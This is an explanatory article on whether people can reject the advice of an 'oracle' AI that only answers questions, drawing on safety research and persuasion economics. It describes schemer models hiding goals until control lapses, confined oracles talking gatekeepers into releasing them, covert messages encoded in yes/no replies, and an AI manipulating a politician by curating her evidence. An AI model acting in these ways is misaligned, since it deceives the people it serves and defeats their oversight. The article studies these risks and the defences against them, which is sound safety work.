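# Persuasive oracles: can people reject the advice of an AI that only answers questions?

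## What an oracle is, and what the right to reject its answers is meant to do

An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering people's questions. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Someone might ask an oracle how to treat a disease or where to build a dam, then decide whether to act on the answer. A chatbot that only replies in text is an oracle, but it stops being one if it is given control of a web browser or a bank account.

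Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with other designs, which Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 15*, summarizes. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own goals, which may be very long-range. Bostrom also discusses tools, which are software not designed to pursue goals, such as a route planner that scores the possible routes and displays the best. These distinctions are loose. Bostrom thinks each kind of system could more or less do the work of the others, and an oracle could internally be a tool, or an agent with goals that can act only through its answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, doubts that a powerful oracle could do without goals, because finding the few right answers among countless wrong ones already takes a directed search. If he is right, a system that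 only answers questions may still pursue goals in producing its answers.

People like the oracle design because a person decides whether to act on the answer. A genie told to end a famine starts acting, whereas an oracle asked how to end one returns a page of text, and nothing more happens unless a person agrees. That person holds a veto, meaning the right and the practical ability to reject the answer and do something else. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), this is why safety researchers saw promise in oracles, which affect the world only through the user. Grace reports a related point from Bostrom, that a developer who plans to physically confine a genie may do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that libertarians, communists and religious groups would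 each want to build their own values into an AI that acts for itself, but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately.

However, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfect box lets the answers reach the world, and that a skilful enough oracle might talk its controllers into granting it more control. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had already looked for weaknesses on the human side in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012).

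The veto also does nothing to protect a third person whom the asker means to hurt, because the asker holds it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model an oracle in a contest between a defender and an attacker that cannot tell which of them is reading its advice. They prove that if the public advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy, an attacker can always compute his, provided he has at least her computing power and can solve certain systems of equations. This holds for almost all two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The right to reject the advice does not protect the defender here, because the attacker has no wish to reject it.

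### What the veto needs in order to work

A veto protects people only if they can tell bad answers from good ones (an ability known as discrimination), are willing to refuse, and have a decent alternative when they do.

Discrimination depends on evidence. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the relevant cues have to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice them and read them correctly. An oracle supplies many of those cues itself. A patient who asks about a rare disease may learn which trials exist from the same answer that recommends the drug, so if the answer is slanted, so is the information the patient would use to check it. Grace raises a further difficulty with having an AI describe its plan before anyone approves it. A large plan has more consequences than anyone can read about, so the AI must summarise. If it misunderstands what people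 value, it doesn't know which details they would object to, and it can leave those out without meaning to hide anything.

People also let through answers that they suspect are wrong. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs self-control and fitting intentions as well as knowledge and causal power. Their example is someone whose mind wanders during the dull job of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Employers can make this worse with productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly, as Gaube and colleagues mention. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking, makes people both less able to discriminate between right and wrong answers and less willing to reject the wrong ones.

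The value of a right to reject an oracle's answers depends partly on what happens after someone uses it. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections. Even an option that works can be nearly useless if there is no good alternative to the oracle. Armstrong imagines an oracle so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does. Similarly, a clinic that let its specialists go after buying a diagnostic system may doubt a diagnosis and have nobody else to ask. The community health workers in India whom *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes are in a better position. A worker who rejects a correct answer from the chatbot can still rely on her training, her supervisors and her peers, as she did before the chatbot came, so she loses little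 by rejecting it.

Formal authority to reject an answer guarantees none of this. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, the strength of a veto has to be measured.

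### A worked example

Suppose an oracle issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad. A reviewer rejects 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The reviewer therefore stops 30 bad recommendations and lets 20 through, but also rejects 95 good ones. Of the 875 recommendations that go through, about 2.3% are bad, compared with 5% without a reviewer.

Now suppose the oracle's wording becomes more persuasive, and the reviewer catches only 20% of the bad recommendations, so 40 of them pass. The reviewer still has the same formal power to reject recommendations. Refusals fall only from 125 to 105, so a manager who counted them might not notice the change.

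*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats spotting inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem, like a radar operator picking out aircraft from noise. The standard measure of how well a reviewer tells bad answers from good ones is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of bad answers the reviewer rejects, F is the share of good answers the reviewer rejects, and z converts a share into units on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. The reviewer's d′ starts at 1.53 and drops to 0.44.

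The same 40 bad recommendations could also pass because the reviewer has become reluctant to object. This reviewer can still tell good recommendations from bad as well as before (d′ is still 1.53), but rejects one only when very sure. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a reviewer with this d′ who catches 20% of the bad recommendations rejects fewer than 1% of the good ones.

| Reviewer | Bad ones that pass | Good ones lost | Total refusals |
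|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 95 | 125 |
| Worse discrimination | 40 | 95 | 105 |
| Same discrimination, less willing to refuse | 40 | about 8 | about 18 |

Better evidence might help the reviewer who can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. It would do less for the one who is reluctant to reject answers, perhaps because their boss dislikes delays. The 40 failures alone don't show which problem a reviewer has. We also need to know how often the reviewer rejects good answers.

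Whether reviewing recommendations is worthwhile depends partly on how good the fallback is. Let h be the harm from accepting a bad recommendation instead of using the fallback, and g the loss from using the fallback instead of a good recommendation. Compared with accepting everything, the original reviewer avoids 30h and gives up 95g, so reviewing is worthwhile if h is more than about 3.2 times g. With the persuasive wording, the reviewer avoids only 10h for the same 95g, so h must exceed 9.5 times g. A worse fallback makes g larger and h smaller, since even a bad recommendation may be little worse than the fallback. If the fallback is bad enough, accepting everything becomes the sensible policy.

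### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow advice. The 20 bad recommendations that pass are cases of over-reliance, following advice when rejecting it would have been better. The 95 good ones that are rejected are cases of under-reliance, the opposite mistake. Someone who accepts everything from an oracle that is right 95% of the time will have a good record without distinguishing good answers from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard, under which people rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

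Studies usually measure this with a set-up that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides how to use the advice. Definitions vary, which affects the numbers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on teams who answered questions with AI help, counts over-reliance only where people had the right answer and switched to a wrong one from the AI. That happened in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were right at first, though the figure rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. Under-reliance occurred in 3.9% of the opportunities for help. The 1.7% excludes cases where people had no good answer to begin with and took a bad one from the AI. That is a large omission for oracles, because people mostly consult them about things they don't know.

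Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* treats over-reliance as the more serious error for health workers, because a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This seems right where ordinary care is adequate, but where it isn't, rejecting a correct answer can do just as much harm.

### Mistakes, approval-seeking and hidden aims

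Bad answers have different causes, and the veto works better against some than others. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra compares people training a powerful AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave, and three kinds can pass the interview: saints, who want to help; sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and schemers, who have agendas of their own.

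An honest oracle can still be wrong because its data are poor or its reasoning is flawed, but nothing selects its errors for being hard to spot. The user can check a source, get a second opinion, or ask the oracle how sure it is and expect an honest answer, though not always an accurate one.

An oracle trained to win approval is harder to check than an honest one. Human evaluators penalize the errors they notice and reward the ones they miss, so the errors that survive training will tend to be ones that people can't see. Cotra gives the example of a financial adviser model that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. This can happen even if the model isn't plotting against its customers. A reviewer who caught 60% of an honest oracle's errors therefore has no reason to expect the same rate with an oracle trained to win approval.

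An oracle with aims of its own can choose when to be wrong. In Cotra's scenario, a model trained to design drugs develops a drive to understand physics and chemistry, works out that its trainers would correct this, and behaves well until they can no longer control it. The user then learns little from a long run of good answers, since a model that sincerely wants to help (a "saint") and one that only pretends to (a "schemer") would both give them. A schemer would also give the 50 bad recommendations out of 1,000 when the stakes are high and the reviewer is weak, rather than at random. People disagree about whether training will produce such systems. Pessimists expect schemers, while optimists, Cotra reports, expect training to find models that roughly share the intended spirit of the task. Some optimists also think her analogy makes models too human.

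*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a way to study the problem on a small scale. A chess player gets advice from an oracle that has been randomly assigned a fixed goal, either to make the player win or to make the player lose. The player can easily reject the advice and choose his or her own move, but telling good advice from bad is hard. The paper raises the question of whether a friendly oracle might suggest only moves whose value the player can understand.

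### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice through communication, whether or not the means are fair, and it doesn't require intent. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. It cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google didn't intend LaMDA to convince him of that.

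Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting around their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's own scrutiny. This distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) observes that many conversations contain both. One popular test is whether the influence bypasses rationality. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test misses some real manipulation and wrongly includes some innocent influence. For example, people believe what others tell them without consciously reasoning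 about it, but ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation.

Defining manipulation by intent also causes problems. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* quotes a definition that requires manipulation to be intentional and covert. Under that definition, an oracle that flatters its users only because flattery scored well in training would probably not count as manipulative. A definition based on the means of influence includes such an oracle, which makes it more useful to the person being influenced.

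An oracle that persuades only by fair means can still give an unsafe answer. If it is honest but starts from one false premise, it can argue openly, cite real evidence and talk a reviewer out of a correct refusal, because the reviewer's knowledge limits how well they can check the argument.

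## Arguments about whether a persuasive oracle leaves people free to refuse

The case against the veto starts with the fact that many questions have several true answers, and the oracle's choice among them can decide what the listener does next. Suppose a health minister asks why hospital waiting times are so long. The oracle could point to a shortage of nurses or to missed appointments. Both are real causes, but the first answer leads to a hiring programme and the second to text-message reminders. If the oracle picked its answer to bring about one of these policies, its plan included the minister's free decision.

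Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, doubts that a powerful oracle could do without goals. He also asks whether the oracle takes the consequences of its answers into account, and whether it values them as the people asking do. If it ignores the consequences, it won't warn anyone that a correct answer will do damage. If it weighs them by values that people don't share, it may steer people toward outcomes they don't want. If it weighs them by all the right values, its builders have already solved the problem that the oracle was supposed to let them avoid.

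A reader argues in the comments that advice is the oracle's actuator, the part through which a machine moves things. This comes closer than Yudkowsky does to saying that choosing answers by their effects is a way of acting. The objection doesn't apply to everything that influences people. A barometer changes people's plans, but its reading doesn't depend on which plans they will make. Much of the later work tries to build oracles that are more like barometers.

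### The person as the weak point

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, attributes much of the danger to the oracle's human operator. Engineers can physically confine the oracle and deny it access to manufacturing, so its fastest route to power is to persuade someone. It could offer each person what that person most wants, such as money for a selfish gatekeeper or an end to hunger or disease for a kind one, so altruism is no defence. In informal role-plays in which one person played a confined AI and another its gatekeeper, some gatekeepers agreed to release the AI, though a handful of uncontrolled games can't show how often this would happen.

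Shorter answers slow persuasion but don't stop it. Armstrong considers an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Such an oracle would need much longer to persuade anyone, but every extra question gives it another chance to pass on a hidden message. Twenty replies can form about 3.5 billion sequences (3 to the power of 20). The replies can also steer people through their plain meaning. Suppose a team asks whether each of ten approaches to a disease will work, and the oracle replies "yes" to one and "undetermined" to the other nine. The team will probably fund the approach that got the "yes". The nine "undetermined" replies give the team nothing to reject, because a careful oracle would also reply that way when it couldn't determine the answer.

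Armstrong later made an argument that begins with a malicious oracle but doesn't depend on one. People ask an evil but confined oracle to design future societies, which they inspect and then approve or reject. The oracle has to carry out an approved design faithfully, so it can do harm only through its choice of what to show. Because any inspection covers far less than the whole society, the oracle can hide misery in the parts nobody inspects. Armstrong calls the result a siren world. He then replaces the evil oracle with a program that searches every possible society for the one inspectors would rate highest. These societies include siren worlds and "marketing worlds", which may hide nothing terrible but put everything into impressing the inspectors. A society that is actually good is unlikely to come first, because it spends its effort on other things.

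A larger search is more likely to pick a design that impresses inspectors regardless of its quality. Suppose ordinary designs get between 0 and 10 points, roughly in line with their quality, but one design in 100,000 impresses inspectors so much that they give it 20 points however good or bad it is. A search through 100 designs has about a 0.1% chance of including one of these. A search through a million will include about ten, and one of them will win. The veto then does little good, because the inspectors judge the winner by the same standards that the search used to pick it.

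Armstrong proposes searching less hard. People could take the first acceptable design, or pick at random among the acceptable ones, where good designs may well outnumber siren worlds because hiding misery takes extra machinery. They could also limit the options to, for example, twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, which give about 33 million possible futures. Armstrong thinks a set that small is unlikely to contain a marketing world, provided that none of the options was itself built to win approval. At the invented rate above, however, 33 million designs would include more than 300 dazzling ones. How well a limited search protects people depends on how rare such designs actually are, which is unknown.

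### Narrow questions, second opinions and previews

Defenders of the veto can reply that nobody has to ask an oracle to redesign society. People can ask narrow questions whose answers they can check and whose effects they can undo. They can also compare several oracles and ask what would happen if they followed the advice. How well this works depends on the question, as the examples of a bulldozer design and an economic reform plan show.

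Engineers can calculate the loads on a bulldozer's blade, build one machine, test it in a fenced field, and scrap it if it breaks down. An economic reform takes years to show its effects, and because other things change in the meantime, economists may still disagree about whether it worked. A government can repeal the law but can't bring back the firms that closed because of it. A trial in one region would help, at least for reforms that a single region can adopt. The bulldozer isn't entirely safe either. Armstrong warns that an oracle could hide undetectable "poison pills" in brilliant technology, so it is better to ask for a simple machine that the engineers fully understand.

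When nobody has time to check every answer, people can extend this approach by checking a random sample. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then exhaustively testing perhaps a thousand of the answers. The testers must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the test questions. If all thousand answers are right, the testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. But an oracle that tells one important lie in a million answers has a 99.9% chance of passing such a test. The method suits questions about bulldozer parts, but it excludes most economic reforms because people couldn't work out the right answer themselves however long they took.

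Armstrong also proposes checking oracles against each other by asking several slightly different ones the same question while preventing them from communicating. The truth is easy for all of them to find, but a lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one. If three oracles each err 5% of the time, independently, all three err on only about one question in 8,000. If their errors have a common cause, such as the same faulty data, all three could err on as many as one in 20. When the oracles disagree, engineers can test three bulldozer designs, but a finance minister given three conflicting reforms, each with a fluent defence, still has to judge the economics and may choose the most convincing.

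Previews have the same problem. A forecast that the bulldozer will push eight tonnes up a given slope is easy to test, but a forecast that a reform will cut unemployment in ten years is another answer from the oracle, and the minister can't check it any better than the reform itself. The minister could instead ask for early milestones, such as the number of new businesses after six months, and stop the reform if it misses them. The minister would then have evidence on which to base a veto, unless the serious harm came after the milestones.

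### Two designs that take away the reward for persuasion

People could also change what the oracle gains by persuading them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe two ways to do this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a version of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gives whatever answer brings the most reward, and at least one possible answer would lead to its release, which brings the greatest reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer.

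Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote:

1. People ask for a quantity that a machine can look up later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers. With some small probability, a random event called an erasure then hides the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
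4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. One suitable rule is S = −(F − o)². Its expected value is −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)², where E(F) and Var(F) are the mean and variance of F over the cases where an erasure happens. The oracle can change only the last term, so it does best by answering o = E(F), its honest estimate. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, whatever they do.

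Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made its basic profit. If investors saw it, the profit became 70% of the basic figure plus 60% of the prediction, so a company with a basic profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when the prediction was unseen but not when investors saw it, because the network had learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. An oracle scored on answers that people read could have predicted 10.5 for this company and been exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual design removes the reward for such self-fulfilling predictions, but its predictions are wrong when people see them.

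This method has other drawbacks. The automatic system must be able to score the answer and resist manipulation. To learn whether a treatment works, doctors have to give it in some of the cases where the oracle's opinion was erased before they saw it. They also can't ask a second oracle in those cases, because the first might then be predicting a world in which people act on the second one's answer. To learn how long a bulldozer design will last, a manufacturer would have to build some of the machines without seeing the forecast. To learn the effects of an economic reform, a government would sometimes have to enact it without the forecast and wait years for the score, which few governments would do.

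The low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list of answers that people have already judged safe, so it can't give a manipulative speech. The list might hold the names of companies, with the oracle rewarded according to how the chosen company's shares rank against the others over the next week. The reward is R = (n − r) / (n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank, which gives 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The oracle must maximize only its next reward, or it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

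Because people read these answers, the oracle's predictions can again be self-fulfilling. If investors rush to buy whichever share the oracle names, the oracle can make a mediocre share the best performer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Splitting a long answer between oracles is also risky. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits (32 possibilities) but need one of 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply 5 bits, but the two halves might combine into a dangerous message that nobody approved. Splitting the answer is safe only if people can verify the first half and settle the reward for it before asking for the second.

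For answers that are hard to score, such as which research project to fund, the paper suggests funding the oracle's choice alongside a random one and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. Judges may compare the two projects using their own impressions. This allows many more kinds of questions, but it weakens the protection, because the oracle is rewarded more for choosing projects that impress the judges. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers also removes its explanation. A minister who hears only "reform number three" can't be argued into it, but has less information for deciding whether to refuse.

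Both designs assume that the oracle pursues the reward its designers specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which that assumption failed. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, where the coin was usually at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. An oracle could similarly learn to pursue a goal that coincided with accurate forecasts in training, and that goal might depend on what its readers do.

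### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, wants to build an oracle that has no goals. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues call it Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Bengio and colleagues warn that even an AI that only maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might improve that accuracy by making the world more predictable. They therefore want to train the system on fixed data, with no feedback from the effects of its answers. They also suggest using a second instance of the system as a guardrail, which would, for example, block an election forecast if publishing it were likely to swing the vote.

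In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that it had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues against current training on the grounds that teaching models to please people teaches them to "care" about the effects of what they write.

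*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for the part of the system that makes predictions. Its training data would record most text as claims. For example, the data would record that an author wrote that a drug works, and the predictor would estimate whether it does. This should keep the predictor from copying people's goals along with their words. Training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it would never favour one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of its answers.

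When the predictor is in use, a guardrail compares the chance of a specified harm if it releases an answer with the chance if it doesn't. It measures the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

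The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so the main worry is a predictor that understates harm. The paper's central theorem bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor at C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. Nobody has measured either value for a real system.

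The theorem also leaves out much of what could make someone accept a bad answer. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. It assumes that silence is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. For example, a doctor who asks whether two drugs are safe together may have to treat the patient even without an answer. Someone who has come to depend on the predictor could also be steered by which questions it declines, as with the oracle that kept saying "undetermined".

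Scientist AI is still mostly a design. The 2026 safety case states what the claim-labelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Scientist AI* to ask the system only how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer, an idea borrowed from the counterfactual oracle. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem and that they are testing each component at increasing scale. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced proposals for experiments to test the safety case's assumptions and said that agentic extensions were the current direction of research.

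Bengio believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026. Critics doubt the approach would be so reliable in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is one reason LawZero has a prominent board.

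### How persuasive could an oracle become?

All this matters more if an AI could become far more persuasive than any person. Bengio and colleagues compare such an AI to a clever adult, who can easily talk a child into something that isn't in the child's interest. An AI might have a similar advantage over adults, through greater knowledge, better reasoning and a willingness to ignore ethical limits. People's defences against manipulation by other people may not work against unfamiliar methods, just as the best Go players could not foresee the strategies AI systems used to beat them.

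The comparisons with Go and with children settle little. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, but a program that practises persuasion on a simulated person learns what works on the simulation, which may not work on real people. Unlike most children, an adult can sleep on a decision, ask a colleague or adopt a rule of refusing certain requests however good the argument sounds. Argument also has limits, because it has to start from something the listener already believes, and the listener may check a claim about the world and find it false. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that trying to persuade people is also risky for an AI with a secret plan, since anyone who isn't convinced may tell others. They add that the AI could reduce that risk by building trust first, or by only nudging someone who is already torn between two choices.

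Research on human persuasion gives some support to the sceptics. Well-known sales techniques, such as getting people to agree to a small request before making a large one, have small and unreliable effects on average. People also resist group pressure more easily when someone else dissents. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people who heard a whole group give an obviously wrong answer went along with it about a third of the time. When one other person disagreed with the group, the rate dropped to between 5% and 10%. Experiments can measure how much today's chatbots change people's minds, but they can't show how persuasive a much more capable system would be.

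*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, argues against picturing AI persuasion as a salesman pushing a product. It imagines a politician whose AI has given her excellent advice for a long time. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her that a longtime adviser is undermining her. A think-tank report and a flood of emails from voters seem to support this, but the AI influenced both. When she asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives her the weakest version. According to the essay, an AI probably couldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but it wouldn't need to.

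The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen. The essay says they are already adopting it, and mentions plans to put leading models on the Pentagon's networks. The second is that humans are too stubborn to believe what they have reason not to, but the essay argues that a useful AI gives them strong reasons to believe it. The third is that the truth will prevail. The essay argues that this is doubtful because people often keep false beliefs when others try to correct them, and here the AI may also choose which corrections they see. A rival AI might expose the lie if it were willing and able to, but the politician might still dismiss the lie as an ordinary mistake or start trusting the rival too much.

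Much of this depends on one AI controlling nearly everything the politician sees. If the adviser can walk into her office with his diary and emails, she has evidence the AI didn't select, and Asch's results suggest that even one dissenting voice could help. The point about trust holds up better because it doesn't require superhuman skill. Suppose one in 500 of the AI's claims is false, believing a false one wastes 200 hours, and checking a claim takes an hour. Checking all 500 takes 500 hours and saves 200, so a sensible person stops checking. An AI with aims of its own could then lie only when the lie would do far more damage than that and the claim looks just like the others.

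## Mathematical models of advice that can be refused

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of an adviser whose listener can reject the advice. The simplest models assume that the listener never makes a mistake in reasoning. This assumption is unrealistic, but it rules out gullibility as an explanation for any influence the adviser still has.

### A listener who reasons perfectly

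*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The same numbers can be used for an oracle that is rewarded whenever someone adopts its plan. Suppose 30% of plans are good, and adopting a bad plan is as harmful to the person as rejecting a good one. She then adopts a plan only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without advice, she rejects every plan and is right 70% of the time.

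If the oracle told her the truth about every plan, she would adopt 30 out of 100. The oracle can get more plans adopted by recommending every good plan and also recommending each bad one with probability 3/7. On average, it then recommends the 30 good plans and 30 of the 70 bad ones. She knows this rule, so she works out that a recommended plan has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for her to say yes. She therefore adopts all 60, including the 30 bad ones.

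She is right about 70 of the 100 plans: the 30 good ones she adopts and the 40 bad ones she rejects. She would have been right just as often with no advice, so on average the oracle has done her no harm. But it has steered her into adopting 60 plans when she would otherwise have adopted none. The oracle alone has benefited from its knowledge, whereas truthful advice would have made her right every time.

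This works because Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with. Of every 100 plans, the oracle lets her know that 40 are bad and leaves her 50% confident in each of the other 60 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The oracle loses nothing by telling her that a plan is bad, since she would have rejected it anyway. If p is the share of good plans and t is the confidence she needs, she will adopt at most p/t of the plans, because at least a share t of those she adopts must be good. Here that is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would get the adviser a better result with such a listener.

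The person being advised is harder to steer when a bad plan would do more harm. If h is the harm from adopting a bad plan and g is the loss from missing a good one, she adopts a plan only when her confidence that it is good is at least t = h/(h + g). If h is nine times g, t is 0.9, and the oracle can get at most a third of its plans adopted, in which case a tenth of the adopted plans are bad.

An auditor would find no mistakes in her refusals, because every plan she rejects is bad. All her mistakes are among the plans she accepts. Limiting the oracle to short answers wouldn't help her. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that anything an adviser can achieve with elaborate evidence, it can also achieve by just naming an action, which the listener then takes. In this example, the oracle only needs to say "adopt" or "reject".

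She would benefit from being able to adopt plans partially. If her best policy were to spend on each plan in proportion to her confidence in it, she would spend 30% of the maximum on average whatever rule the oracle used, because her confidence must average 30%. The oracle gains from a yes-or-no decision because a small change in belief at the threshold can switch her from rejecting a plan to adopting it.

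The claim that she is no worse off depends on strong assumptions. She has to know the oracle's rule, start with the right odds and calculate correctly. The oracle has to stick to the rule after it has seen the plan, and nobody else can supply information. Kamenica (2019) makes the first assumption part of the definition of "Bayesian persuasion", which applies to listeners who understand how the information they receive was produced. If she wrongly believes that the oracle is truthful, it can recommend all 100 plans, and she will adopt them all and be right about only 30.

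Some human advisers are bound in this way. Drug companies, for example, must register the design of a trial before it starts. An AI model whose developers have stopped training it also follows a kind of fixed rule, and people could estimate how often it recommends bad plans by testing it on plans whose quality they know. That is hard for new kinds of plan, and a model that recognised the test might follow a different rule during it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, a forum post that applies the theory to persuasive AI, Tadepalli adds that the mathematical model requires a list of the possible states of the world, which would be impossible to write in most real cases.

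### Advisers who can say anything

Now suppose the oracle looks at each plan first and can then say anything, true or false, without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk. If any form of words got her to adopt a plan, the oracle would use those words for every plan, so she would learn nothing from them. She therefore goes back to rejecting every plan, and the oracle loses the 60 acceptances it could win by binding itself to a rule.

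The outcome depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, an adviser who wants the same thing as the listener can reveal everything and be believed, but when one side's gain is the other's loss, the advice tells the listener nothing useful. For cases in between, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the adviser in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

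Suppose a project needs between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. The oracle knows the true figure and the manager wants to allow exactly that long, but the oracle is rewarded most when the manager allows 10 days more. If the manager believed its exact figures, the oracle would add 10 days. The manager would then subtract 10, and the oracle would add more. Exact figures therefore can't be credible, but "under 30 days" and "over 30 days" can be. The manager allows 15 days after the first message and 65 after the second, the midpoint of each range. When the project needs exactly 30 days, the oracle would like 40, which is 25 days from both. It prefers the first message for any shorter project and the second for any longer one, so it has no reason to misreport.

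The ranges here are 30 and 70 days wide because neighbouring ranges differ in width by four times the bias, a rule derived in lecture slides from Columbia University. With a bias of 5 days, the oracle could credibly use three ranges. With a bias of 25 days or more, its answers would give the listener no useful information.

The vagueness hurts both the manager and the oracle. The manager's typical error is about 18 days, compared with 29 days without advice and no error with honest advice. The oracle would also get closer to what it wants if it could commit to telling the truth. Committing to a rule would therefore help both sides here, whereas in the earlier example it let the oracle take all the benefit of its knowledge.

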